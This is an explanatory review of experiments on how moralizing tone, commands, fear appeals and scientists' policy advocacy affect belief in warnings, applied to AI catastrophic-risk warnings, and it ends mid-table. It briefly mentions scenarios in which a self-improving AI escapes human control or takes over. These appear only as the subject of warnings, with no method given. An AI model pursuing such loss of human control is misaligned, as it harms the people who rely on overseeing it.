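# How Moralizing Tone Affects Whether People Accept Warnings of Risk, from Public Health and Climate to AI

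## What is a moralizing tone, and how could it change belief in a warning?

A warning is a statement that something people value is in danger. Doctors warn about smoking, climate scientists about warming, and some AI researchers about the systems they build. The person giving a warning often adds moral judgments about what others should do, who is at fault and who has behaved well, and listeners react to these judgments along with the warning. Psychologists and health researchers have run many experiments on those reactions, mostly in public health and climate. The question here is how the moral judgments affect belief in the warning and trust in the person giving it.

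A *risk claim* is a factual statement that some harm may happen, with or without a stated probability. A *normative claim* is a statement of what should be done. A *moralizing tone* is wording that turns a risk claim into a judgement of people, through blame, duty, shame or a suggestion that the speaker is morally better. A *moral argument* supports a position by appealing to right and wrong, and a speaker can make one without a moralizing tone.

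Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) describes two kinds of scenario. In one, a system that improves itself ends up controlling people. In the other, a rogue state or criminals use AI to do the damage. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, but experts still disagree about how likely these outcomes are. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The journalist Carl Franzen replied in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that he worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,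 Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, lists loss of control among the risks and describes evidence on AI risks in general as slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

### One warning, several wordings

The sentence "Advanced AI may escape human control and cause a catastrophe" only states a risk. Adding a number, as Hubinger did, makes the claim more precise, but it still only states a risk. With other additions, the speaker is doing more than stating a risk.

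| What the speaker adds | How the sentence continues | Moralizing tone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Advanced AI may escape human control and cause a catastrophe." | No |
| A recommendation | "… so governments should slow its development." | No. This is a normative claim. |
| A command | "… so you must stop building it. There is no choice." | Borderline |
| Blame | "… and the companies building it are gambling with our lives." | Yes |
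| Moral superiority | "… which is why I resigned, as anyone with a conscience would." | Yes |
| Alarm | "… and your children may not live to grow up." | No. It is frightening, but the speaker judges nobody. |
| A moral argument | "… and it is wrong to expose people to that danger without their consent." | Not by itself |

Changing a warning's tone while keeping its prediction the same does not affect whether the prediction is true. For example, whether an advanced AI system escapes control does not depend on whether the person who predicted it was rude.

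A command that uses "must" is a borderline case because the word can be used with or without moral judgement. A fire warden who shouts "you must leave the building" is not judging anyone's character. Psychologists call such wording freedom-threatening language, and it can annoy people even when it has no moral content. "Must" becomes moralizing when the speaker means that only a bad person would refuse.

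The blame version uses a real quotation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate followed soon after, so anyone reading the news that week met both an accusation and a bare probability. Comparing how people reacted to the two would not isolate the effect of tone, because Coxon had also just given up his job, while Hubinger had given a number. Bengio and colleagues show restraint in a much longer work, which describes the risks and makes no specific policy recommendations.

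### Where scholars draw the line

Some people use "moralizing" more broadly than the sense above. *Resisting Moralisation in Health Promotion* (Brown, 2018) distinguishes moralisation from moralism. Moralisation is a social process in which an activity people used to regard as morally neutral, such as smoking, comes to count as right or wrong, usually without anyone intending it. Moralism is something a particular speaker does, and Brown associates it with a "superior attitude" and with pronouncements about how others ought to behave. The blame and superiority versions of the AI warning are moralism in her sense.

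Kraaijeveld (2025), in *Should governments moralize health?*, prefers a neutral and much wider definition, in which to moralize health is to give it a moral quality or direction. By that definition every moral argument is moralizing, even a kind one. He then sorts cases by whether the speaker praises or condemns, and by whether the target is a person, a behaviour or society as a whole. Applied to AI, "the people building this are reckless" condemns people, "building this is reckless" condemns a behaviour, and "a society that keeps control of its machines is a better one" praises a collective outcome. Kraaijeveld doubts that these categories stay separate in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic officials used both "don't kill granny" and "protect ya grandma!", and he expects praise for one choice to turn quickly into blame for those who made the other. Similarly, an engineer who hears that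 building advanced AI is reckless will probably take it as criticism of herself.

Brown argues that even plain health information can encourage moral judgement, because it suggests that people can and should change their habits and are therefore responsible if they fall ill. Philosophers usually hold people responsible only if they had control over what they did and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If Brown is right, someone who trains AI systems for a living may hear the bare AI warning as an accusation, while a member of the public, who has no control over how companies train those systems, can hear it as news.

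Researchers sometimes call messages "moral" when they have no moralizing tone, so the wide and narrow definitions also matter for reading experiments. Arhiri, Gherman and Holman (2022), in *Using Moralization as a Persuasion Strategy in Public Health Messages*, randomly assigned 612 Romanian adults who had never smoked or vaped to see one of three posters. The "immoral" poster carried the words "Vaping kills!", the "moral" one "Vaping saves lives!", and the neutral one placeholder Latin. Participants then read about an invented future study of vaping and rated how much they trusted it. When the study reported health benefits, the average trust score was 30.4 among those who had seen "Vaping kills!", 37.5 in the neutral group, and 47.0 among those who had seen "Vaping saves lives!"

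Arhiri and colleagues interpret this as an effect of moralized attitudes, meaning views that people hold as a matter of right and wrong and that change little when costs and benefits change. They may be right, and their participants did rate vaping as more of a moral issue after either slogan than after the Latin. But both slogans are also claims about risk. People who have just been told by health officials that vaping kills have a factual reason to doubt a study that found otherwise. The posters contained no blame, and the experiment cannot separate this factual reason from a moral one.

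A speaker can be right to blame somebody and still make the audience less receptive by doing so. *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health* (Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik, 2022) uses "mismoralization" for a different problem, in which people give an issue a moral significance that has no justification.

### Four outcomes that can move apart

Suppose the engineer hears the blame version. Four things might change:

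- her belief in the risk, that is, how likely she thinks the catastrophe is;
- her trust in the speaker, or the speaker's *credibility*: how far she sees him as competent, honest and well-meaning;
- her support for a policy, such as a law to slow development;
- her action, such as signing a letter, changing jobs or sharing the warning.

These need not rise and fall together. She might resent being called a gambler and trust the speaker less, then read the technical case in order to refute him and end up more convinced of the danger. Her neighbour, who has no stake in the matter, might share the accusation at once because it is vivid, and never think about AI policy again. Somebody else might accept every word about the danger and still oppose a slowdown because they think less careful companies would take the lead.

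Climate researchers have measured splits of this kind in real people. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-screening task in which each completed page paid for a real tree. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change produced 12.1% more sharing than the control, the largest increase of any intervention. But it also reduced tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief was low to moderate.

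The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they were tired and impatient. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other interventions appeared to increase planting. The gloomy message tested alarm, so it isn't direct evidence about blame. Participants' belief already averaged about 86 on a 100-point scale, which left little room for any message to raise it, and the best intervention added 2.3 points.

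Messages that don't rely on alarm can also affect some outcomes and not others. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* examined three messages about what other people do or think. None raised belief in climate change. One raised policy support, and another made people more willing to share information but less willing to plant trees. If the study had measured only sharing, that last message would have looked like a success.

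Sometimes a single questionnaire mixes the outcomes. The belief scale in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* has four statements, and one of them, "Taking action to fight climate change is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe", combines a claim about risk with a recommendation. This probably does little harm in the climate data, since people who agreed with one statement tended strongly to agree with the others. The same wording would be more of a problem in a questionnaire about AI, because a person who accepts the danger but thinks no available action will help would score as a partial disbeliever.

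### How tone might do harm, and how it might help

A moralizing tone could plausibly act in four ways to make people less likely to accept a warning. Two involve feelings that have no bearing on whether the warning is true. People may sense that someone is taking a choice away from them and respond with anger and counter-arguments, which psychologists call *reactance*. Kraaijeveld cites evidence that stigmatizing health messages often provoke reactance and backfire. People may also feel reproached and defend their view of themselves as decent by rejecting the message or disparaging the messenger. Arhiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt morally reproached were more likely to refuse COVID-19 vaccination.

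The other two depend on how the audience sees the speaker. They are harder to dismiss as irrational, because most listeners cannot check a claim about future AI systems and have to decide whom to rely on. One is suspicion of motive, because a speaker who blames others may seem to want status, money or a political win. *The (im-)moral scientist?* (Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine, 2022) showed that a suspected motive can lower a speaker's perceived honesty much more than their perceived competence. In the experiment, 140 students in Amsterdam rated fictional scientists on seven-point scales. A university scientist averaged 5.74 on honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness combined, while a pharmaceutical-industry scientist averaged 4.12. Their competence ratings were close, at 6.20 and 5.93. Nobody in that experiment moralized, and drug companies are not AI companies, but the pattern suggests that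 an audience can think a speaker competent and still not believe them.

Finally, people may believe a warning less because its source seems less objective. A scientist who moves from "this is so" to "therefore you should" may look like an advocate who chose the facts to fit. In *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, researchers planned to test this by showing US adults a social media post with a factual claim about face masks, either alone or followed by a claim about what people should do. They predicted that the addition would lower trust. This corresponds to comparing the bare version of the AI example with the recommendation, neither of which assigns blame.

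On the other hand, moral language may be a sign of sincerity. If someone warns of a catastrophe in a flat tone, people may wonder whether he really believes it is coming. Coxon's accusation came with a resignation, which is at least hard to fake.

Moral language may also give people a reason to care about a risk that seems remote or impersonal, by pointing out who would be hurt. Kraaijeveld, who is wary of moralizing, reports two studies consistent with this. In one, moral messages during the pandemic increased people's intentions to help others more than non-moral messages did, especially when the moral messages appealed to heroism. In the other, people who read that flu vaccination was a responsibility to protect others were more willing to get vaccinated than people who read about protecting themselves. As he describes them, both studies tested moral arguments rather than a moralizing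 tone. Both also measured intentions, so neither shows that people came to think the disease was more dangerous.

### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with *random assignment*, in which chance decides who sees which message. Suppose a survey instead found that people who think AI researchers are preachy also doubt the danger. The preaching might have caused the doubt, or people who already doubted might find any warning preachy. If a coin toss decides who reads the bare version and who reads the version with blame, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

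In *preregistration*, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis with a time stamp, usually before they collect data. This stops them from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, stress that preregistration cannot fix a poor design. For example, if the "moral" messages in a study contain no moral judgement, the study does not test the effect of moralizing, even if it was preregistered.

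An *effect size* is a measure of how much difference something makes. For two groups the usual measure is *d*, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The effect size d is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with height. In a sample of 30 male and 30 female 19-year-olds, d was 0.86, and a randomly chosen man had about a 72% chance of being taller than a randomly chosen woman. When d is 0.2, that chance is about 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. In the Amsterdam ratings, the gap between university and industry scientists is a d of about 1.6 for honesty and related traits, and about 0.4 for competence.

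The other common measure is the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two things go together. With two groups of equal size, d converts to r by r = d / √(d² + 4), so the height difference is an r of 0.40. By convention, d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large, as do r values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These are rough guides. Effects in social psychology tend to be smaller, and *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as more realistic values of d for that field. Small effects can still be worth having. *Recalibrating expectations about effect size* gives the example of antihistamines, whose effect on a runny nose is an r of 0.11.

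The size of an effect is separate from its *statistical significance*, which means that the data would be surprising if there were no effect. With tens of thousands of participants, almost any difference is significant, even a trivial one. With a few dozen, mostly large differences are significant, and some of those are large by chance. Journals also prefer positive results, so published studies tend to exaggerate effects. If one small study finds a striking effect of moral tone, the real effect is probably smaller.

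## Do commands make people reject a warning?

Psychologists use reactance theory, which Jack Brehm published in 1966, to explain why a command such as "you must stop building it" can annoy people. Researchers have since tested the theory on many health messages, and several teams have pooled the results, so it is possible to estimate how much less persuasive a command makes a message.

### From threat to denial

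Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, divides reactance theory into four parts: freedom, threat, reactance and restoration. People believe they are free to act, feel and think in certain ways. Anything that makes it harder to exercise one of these freedoms threatens it, and most attempts at persuasion do this at least a little. The threat produces reactance, a motivation to get the freedom back, and people then look for a way to restore it.

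People feel reactance only over freedoms they already believe they have. Someone who never thought of driving without a seat belt as an option loses no freedom when a poster tells her to wear one. The theory also predicts stronger reactance when the freedom matters more to the person.

The most obvious way to restore a freedom is to use it. A student who feels bossed about by an anti-drinking message can go out and get drunk, which researchers call a boomerang effect. But people often can't do the forbidden thing, or don't want to, and Reynolds-Tylus lists several substitutes. The student might come to like binge drinking more, spend time with friends who do it, or smoke instead. He might also disparage whoever wrote the message, or decide that binge drinking isn't a serious problem. So the theory predicts that a command can make people find the source less credible and doubt the danger.

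Reactance may also draw attention to whatever the message forbids. The University of Erfurt's *New Study on Reactance in Health Communication* describes an experiment in which researchers asked one group to give up meat for their health and the environment. Meat-eaters in that group were more upset than meat-eaters who received no such request, and the more annoyed they were, the more meat-related words, such as "sausage", they found in a word grid. Keen meat-eaters may have been both more annoyed by the request and quicker to spot those words, so the correlation only suggests that annoyance drew their attention to meat.

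### How researchers measure each step

For decades nobody measured reactance itself. In 1981 Jack and Sharon Brehm wrote that it could not be measured directly. Researchers instead inferred it from its supposed results, which made it too easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed, even if the message was just dull or unconvincing.

James Dillard and Lijiang Shen challenged this position in 2005 with experiments on flossing and student drinking. They compared four accounts of reactance: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, anger and counter-arguing with separate effects, and a single state in which the effects of the two can't be separated. The single-state account fitted the data best on both topics. Stephen Rains reached the same conclusion in 2013 from a meta-analysis that combined the results of 20 studies, covering 4,942 people.

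A typical experiment now measures each step in turn:

- **Felt threat.** Participants rate how far they agree with four statements, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."
- **Anger.** They rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, from 0 to 4.
- **Negative thoughts.** They write down whatever went through their minds as they read. Assistants split the text into separate thoughts, remove the emotions and anything irrelevant, and count the thoughts that are negative.
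- **Persuasion.** They report their attitude to the advice, or whether they intend to follow it.

Counting thoughts is slow and involves guesswork, since a thought like "Is this claim true?" could be hostile or curious. Many researchers therefore have participants classify their own thoughts, or use a few rating questions instead.

Researchers need the question about felt threat because messages can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as the grammatical errors and poor choice of font that Reynolds-Tylus mentions. Someone who has just read a moralizing message that accuses her will probably also report anger and negative thoughts, and without the threat question, researchers couldn't tell her reaction from a reaction to a command.

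### "Please choose" and "You MUST"

*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (Richards, Curcio and Hall, 2025) reports a small experiment with 190 people in the United States, recruited in April 2021, who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19. Each saw an invented tweet attributed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The mild version read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible." The forceful version read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!"

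Felt threat averaged 3.09 out of 7 among people who read the mild version and 3.97 among those who read the forceful one, a d of about 0.6. The researchers then estimated each link in the chain. The command raised felt threat by 0.94 points. Each extra point of felt threat went with 0.47 more reactance, and each extra unit of reactance went with an attitude to vaccines that was 0.54 points less favourable. Multiplying the three gives the effect of the command on attitude by this route:

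0.94 × 0.47 × (−0.54) = −0.24

That is about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.17 of a standard deviation.

Even this may be an overstatement. The researchers randomized who read the command, but not who got angry. People who already disliked the vaccine would tend to be irritated by any tweet promoting it and would also rate the vaccine lower afterwards, so some of the 0.54 probably reflects opinions they already held. The participants were also young, averaging 24 years old, and the researchers recruited them through their own social networks and social media.

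### How large the effect is across many studies

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. According to a summary in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), it found that forceful wording made people feel that their choices were under threat. That feeling was strongly associated with anger and negative thoughts, which had a consistent but fairly weak association with being less persuaded.

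Results varied widely between studies, and differed by age, gender and type of sample. Reactance may reduce persuasion more among men. Ma and colleagues counted the forceful features in each message, such as "must", exclamation marks, absolute claims and explicit statements that there is no choice. Messages with more of these features did not make people feel more threatened. Because most of the experiments used several features at once, it isn't clear which of them provoke reactance.

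*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), by Jingyuan Jolie Shi and Li Zixi of Hong Kong Baptist University, pools 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 to estimate how strong the links are.

| Link | Average r | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding rather than mild wording, and anger | 0.21 | 28 |
| Commanding rather than mild wording, and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 25 |
| Gain rather than loss framing, and anger | −0.03 | 6 |
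| Gain rather than loss framing, and negative thoughts | −0.01 | 6 |
| Anger, and persuasion | −0.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts, and persuasion | −0.18 | 39 |

The same advice can be framed as a gain or a loss. A gain-framed message about sunscreen promises healthy skin to people who use it, and a loss-framed one warns of skin damage for people who don't. The choice of frame made no detectable difference to reactance, though this result is based on only six effect sizes. That is mildly good news for people who have to deliver warnings, which are almost by definition about loss.

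The table makes it possible to estimate what commanding words cost. If commands make people a little angrier, and angry people are a little less persuaded, then the effect that passes through anger is the product of the two correlations:

- through anger: 0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05
- through negative thoughts: 0.17 × (−0.18) ≈ −0.03

Adding these gives −0.08. But anger and negative thoughts overlap heavily, which is the premise of the entangled model, so the sum counts some of the same reaction twice. The total is probably between −0.05 and −0.08, or a d of 0.10 to 0.16. The vaccine tweet's d of 0.17 is just above that range.

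If 1,000 people read a mild warning, another 1,000 read a commanding one, and half of all the readers accept the warning they read, an r of −0.05 means that about 525 accept the mild version and 475 the commanding one. With an r of −0.08, 540 accept the mild version and 460 the commanding one. That gap would matter to a national health campaign, but someone arguing with a colleague would not notice it.

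This estimate has the same weakness as the tweet experiment. The correlations between anger and persuasion partly reflect the anger of people who had already made up their minds, so the real effect would be smaller. The estimate also leaves out any benefit of a command. Reynolds-Tylus points out that a health message has to be direct about what it recommends, and a blunt "must" is at least clear.

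Hong Kong Baptist University's press release, *Ditch the directives*, goes further. It calls bossiness "the fastest way to kill an initiative" and describes audiences doing the opposite of what the message asked. The correlations don't support those claims. They come from comparisons between forceful and mild wording, so they show only that forceful messages persuade somewhat less. To show that forceful messages backfire, researchers would have to find that people who saw one were less willing to do what it asked than people who saw no message at all.

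Commands look much like other choices in writing a message, which usually have small effects on persuasion that vary from case to case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to mention opposing arguments. For a typical choice, the better option beat the worse one by an average r of only about 0.10. The prediction intervals, which estimate where the next study's result is likely to fall, typically ran from below zero to above it, so the option that is better on average will sometimes be worse in a particular case. Narrowing the analysis to particular conditions changed these results little.

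O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that a small difference between two messages does not mean that either is weak. Two versions of a warning might both convince many people, with little difference between them. If commands behave like the other message choices, avoiding "must" is a sensible default that will sometimes be a mistake.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

The evidence is mostly against the idea that fear makes audiences shut down, though people who dislike dire warnings often claim it does. This claim is separate from the one about reactance, because a message can frighten people without commanding them.

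Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each study compared a message that emphasized a danger with a suitable alternative, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The frightening messages did better, with an average d of 0.29, which means a randomly chosen person who saw one had about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. They looked for circumstances in which fear backfired and found none.

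They also tested several theories about when frightening messages might backfire. One holds that moderate fear motivates people but extreme fear makes them avoid or disparage the message. The data did not support this. Another holds that a frightening message backfires unless it includes an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action and that it will work. Frightening messages without such statements were less effective, but they did not backfire. Messages also worked better when they asked people to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for a repeated habit such as exercise.

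An earlier review, Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), comes closer to measuring belief in a risk. They found that strong fear appeals led people to see a danger as more severe and themselves as more likely to suffer from it, but that fear can also provoke defensive avoidance or reactance. Behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a strong efficacy message.

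Tannenbaum and colleagues cite two meta-analyses with different results from theirs, one that found no effect and another, from 2013, that found negative effects. Theirs is much larger, but only 9% of its articles were unpublished, so the true average effect is probably below 0.29. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were, so the result reflects the effect of frightening content more than the effect of fear itself. An average can also hide a group that reacts badly. The gloomy climate message that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested in 63 countries lowered support for climate policy among people who were already doubtful, which looks like the kind of backfire that Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find.

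Still, frightening warnings do not generally backfire, and a speaker who softens one to avoid this probably makes it somewhat less persuasive without gaining anything.

### Telling people that the choice is theirs

If reactance comes from a threatened freedom, a speaker might prevent it by acknowledging the freedom. Richards, Bessarabova and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages*, tested this with 394 people who read mild or forceful messages about exercise or nutrition. Some messages began with a reminder that the decision was the reader's own, some ended with one, and some had none. The reminders reduced reactance to forceful wording whether they came before or after the advice. As a result, people's attitudes and intentions improved, and the benefit was still there a week later.

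Reminding readers that they have a choice helps mainly when the wording is forceful, as Richards, Curcio and Hall note in the vaccine study. That makes sense, because a polite message leaves little reactance to remove. A writer who can choose the words can get much of the same benefit by leaving out the command. The reminder is more useful to someone who has to pass on an order, such as an official announcing a legal requirement, provided the reader still has some choice.

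Other remedies have done worse. In the vaccine study, half of the participants read a version of the tweet with a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. People who found the joke funny were less reactant, but it also annoyed people regardless of how funny they found it, and on balance it did harm. *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011), a thesis, tested whether warning readers about their own likely reaction would calm them, but the warning made them more reactant.

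Pavey and colleagues (2021) found that telling people not to do something provokes more reactance than telling them to do something, and that the difference is larger when the message comes from an authoritative source. This seemed to be because people saw the "don't" messages as less legitimate requests. Calls to stop building advanced AI may provoke the same reaction, since they are "don't" messages and often come from people with impressive titles.

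### Warnings that ask for belief or for a law

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people's own habits. People who warn about climate change or AI often instead want their audience to believe a claim, or to support a rule that will mainly bind others.

Reactance theory covers beliefs, since it counts opinions among the things people feel free to choose. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* likewise counts any message that seems to impose an opinion as a threat to freedom. The most direct tests come from research on climate change, in which researchers told people that scientists overwhelmingly agree on the facts. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported that such messages caused reactance among people who question the existence of climate change, especially Republicans. *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019) reports a failed attempt to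 repeat the finding in a large national sample of American adults. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, concluded that conservatives may feel some reactance, but that the pooled evidence does not show that the messages backfire.

A plain statement of what scientists believe may irritate some people without pushing them toward the opposite view. But a consensus message only reports a fact and doesn't order anyone to believe it, so studies of such messages are a weak test of warnings that tell people they have no right to doubt. Some audiences may also feel pushed whatever the wording. In two experiments on environmental appeals, *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) found that political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals did, regardless of the message.

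Reactance to a call for regulation should depend largely on whose freedom is at stake. Most members of the public have never thought of themselves as free to build advanced AI, so they should feel little reactance when told that companies must stop building it. An engineer at one of those companies would lose the work she has chosen, and reactance theory predicts that she would react strongly, perhaps by deciding that the speaker is a fool or that the danger is imaginary. This is an inference from the theory, and experiments on diet and vaccination cannot confirm it. It suggests that a command is most likely to put off the people with the most power to act on the warning.

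Commands about other people's welfare can also provoke reactance. Ma and colleagues excluded organ donation from their analysis because the motives differ from those in personal health, but *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* cites a few studies in which forceful appeals for organ donors made people feel threatened and then reactant. One of these studies used harsher wording than a real campaign would. It told readers to "Stop the denial!" and said that "a reasonable person would consent to be an organ donor", which implies that anyone who refuses is unreasonable. The anger this caused may have come from the insult as much as from the pressure, and their effects can't be separated because the experiment combined them.

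## Do experts lose credibility when they say what should be done?

A speaker can recommend action without giving orders. "Governments should slow the development of advanced AI" doesn't use the word "must", and most readers would lose no freedom if governments took the advice. Many scientists still avoid such sentences because they think a recommendation makes them look less objective, and that people who doubt their objectivity will also doubt their facts. If they are right, anyone who warns of a danger has to choose between convincing people that it is real and saying what to do about it.

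Climate scientists have argued for years about whether they lose credibility by saying what should be done. *Advocacy*, an interview study with 47 of them, distinguishes the fear that the public will trust science less from the fear that fellow scientists will doubt the advocate's ability to produce objective knowledge. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, tries to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) is stricter and concludes that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases where science gains more from their involvement than it loses in public trust.

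*Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, by Jon Agley and colleagues, illustrates the logical gap between a fact and a recommendation with a pool of water. You might believe a scientist who says it is safe to jump in, but not want to jump because you have a phone in your pocket. A scientist who says you *should* jump has assumed that safety was your only concern. If you notice this, you may decide that the scientist doesn't understand other people's interests or doesn't care about them.

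### What people say they want from scientists

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Counting 4 and 5 as agreement, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate about science with the general public, and 52% agreed that they should be more involved in making policy. Fewer, 49%, agreed that scientists should "actively advocate for specific policies", while 23% disagreed and the rest chose the midpoint.

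About twice as many people want scientists to advocate as object to it, but support for advocacy is much weaker than for explaining the science. The survey also asked which goals scientists should pursue. People put public health first and military technology last, and they thought scientists were doing too little on health and too much on military technology. Those who thought scientists were neglecting health, energy or poverty tended to trust them less.

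These answers concern scientists in general and unnamed policies. A person who likes the idea of advocacy may still dislike it when a particular scientist recommends a particular law. *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (Strelich, 2016) quotes John Kotcher, a communication researcher, contrasting concrete examples with the "abstract notion of engaging in public policy". Experiments can show people concrete examples.

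### Adding a recommendation to a finding

The cleanest test is a September 2022 experiment by Agley and colleagues, who showed 1,526 US adults one of two versions of a social media post. Both described a real study from April 2020, which found that masks could reduce COVID-19 transmission, hospitalizations and deaths. One version added the study's recommendation that everyone in the United States start wearing masks immediately. Participants had to look at the post for at least 30 seconds and answer one or two questions about its content.

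The researchers predicted that the recommendation would lower trust on five measures, but it did not lower any of them. Overall trust in science and scientists, measured with 21 questions, averaged 3.72 out of 5 in both groups. The scientist's credibility averaged 4.96 out of 7 with the recommendation and 4.87 without it, a d of about 0.06 in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trust in the information was 5.11 with the recommendation and 5.03 without. Chance could easily have produced all of these differences. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.14, so a substantial loss of trust is unlikely.

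Masks were bitterly political in the United States, which makes this a demanding test. But it is also an easy one, because by late 2022 most Americans had heard the advice so often that hearing it again was unlikely to change their opinion of whoever repeated it.

The average could also hide two opposite reactions. The researchers recorded political orientation from 0 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and estimated how the effect of the recommendation varied with it. For one measure, trust in further information from the same author, their estimates imply:

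change in trust = 0.26 − 0.05 × political orientation

By this formula, the recommendation raises trust by 0.26 points among the most liberal readers, barely changes it in the middle, and lowers it by 0.24 points among the most conservative. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the five measures showed the pattern clearly, with a p-value of 0.04, and five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. The effect would also be small compared with the existing disagreement. Trust in the author fell by about 0.27 points for each step towards the conservative end, or 2.7 points across the whole scale.

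*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch experiment that used a text from a website where scientists answer the public's questions about climate. The neutral version, attributed to an invented professor, explained in 331 words that gardens with plants, unlike tiled ones, cool a city and reduce flooding. The advocating version added about 90 words in which the professor said that the government should do more to encourage green gardens, mentioned that he had taken the tiles out of his own, and told readers: "So my message to everyone is: get rid of those garden tiles!"

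In January 2025, 996 Dutch adults each read either the neutral or the advocating version of the professor's text and rated him on nine traits, such as expert, honest and concerned about society. He scored above 5 out of 7 in both versions, and slightly higher when he advocated (d ≈ 0.18). He gained most on sensitivity, while his ratings for expertise, competence and trustworthiness did not differ reliably between versions. Readers of the advocating version were more likely to agree that the text mostly gave the author's opinion, but almost everyone in both groups thought it rested on scientific research.

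It isn't clear that the recommendation itself made him more credible. The advocating text was also more personal and informal, it admitted some uncertainty, and it came from a professor who had followed his own advice, which may itself affect credibility. Its readers felt no more inclined to green their gardens, which was the main purpose of the advocacy. Although hardly anyone feels strongly about garden tiles, van Sebille and colleagues still found a small split by climate concern. Advocacy helped the professor's credibility more among readers who were concerned about climate change, while those with little concern found him slightly less credible when he advocated.

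### Which recommendations do damage

Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University had compared several kinds of advocacy in the summer of 2014. One of his co-authors describes the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. There were six posts:

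- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and impacts of climate change
- the pros and cons of different proposals
- a general call for action
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants
- a call to build more nuclear power plants

Only the call for nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility, according to PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017). The article suggests that people object when a scientist endorses a specific position, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the call to limit emissions from coal plants was just as specific and didn't lower Wilson's credibility. Nuclear power was probably more controversial, or people may not have expected a climate scientist to support it.

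Kotcher and three of his four co-authors then worked with Lindsey Beall to test the effect of controversy directly. Their study, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), gave 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the danger, while others also read a call for either mild or contested legislation. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the contested one was to "require all Americans to get flu shots every year".

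A separate group of 202 people had rated how controversial each proposal was, from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the article that only described the danger.

| Proposal | How controversial | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Signs about hand-washing | 1.81 | +0.22 |
| Severe-weather alerts | 1.83 | +0.28 (significant) |
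| Warning labels on marijuana | 2.25 | −0.05 |
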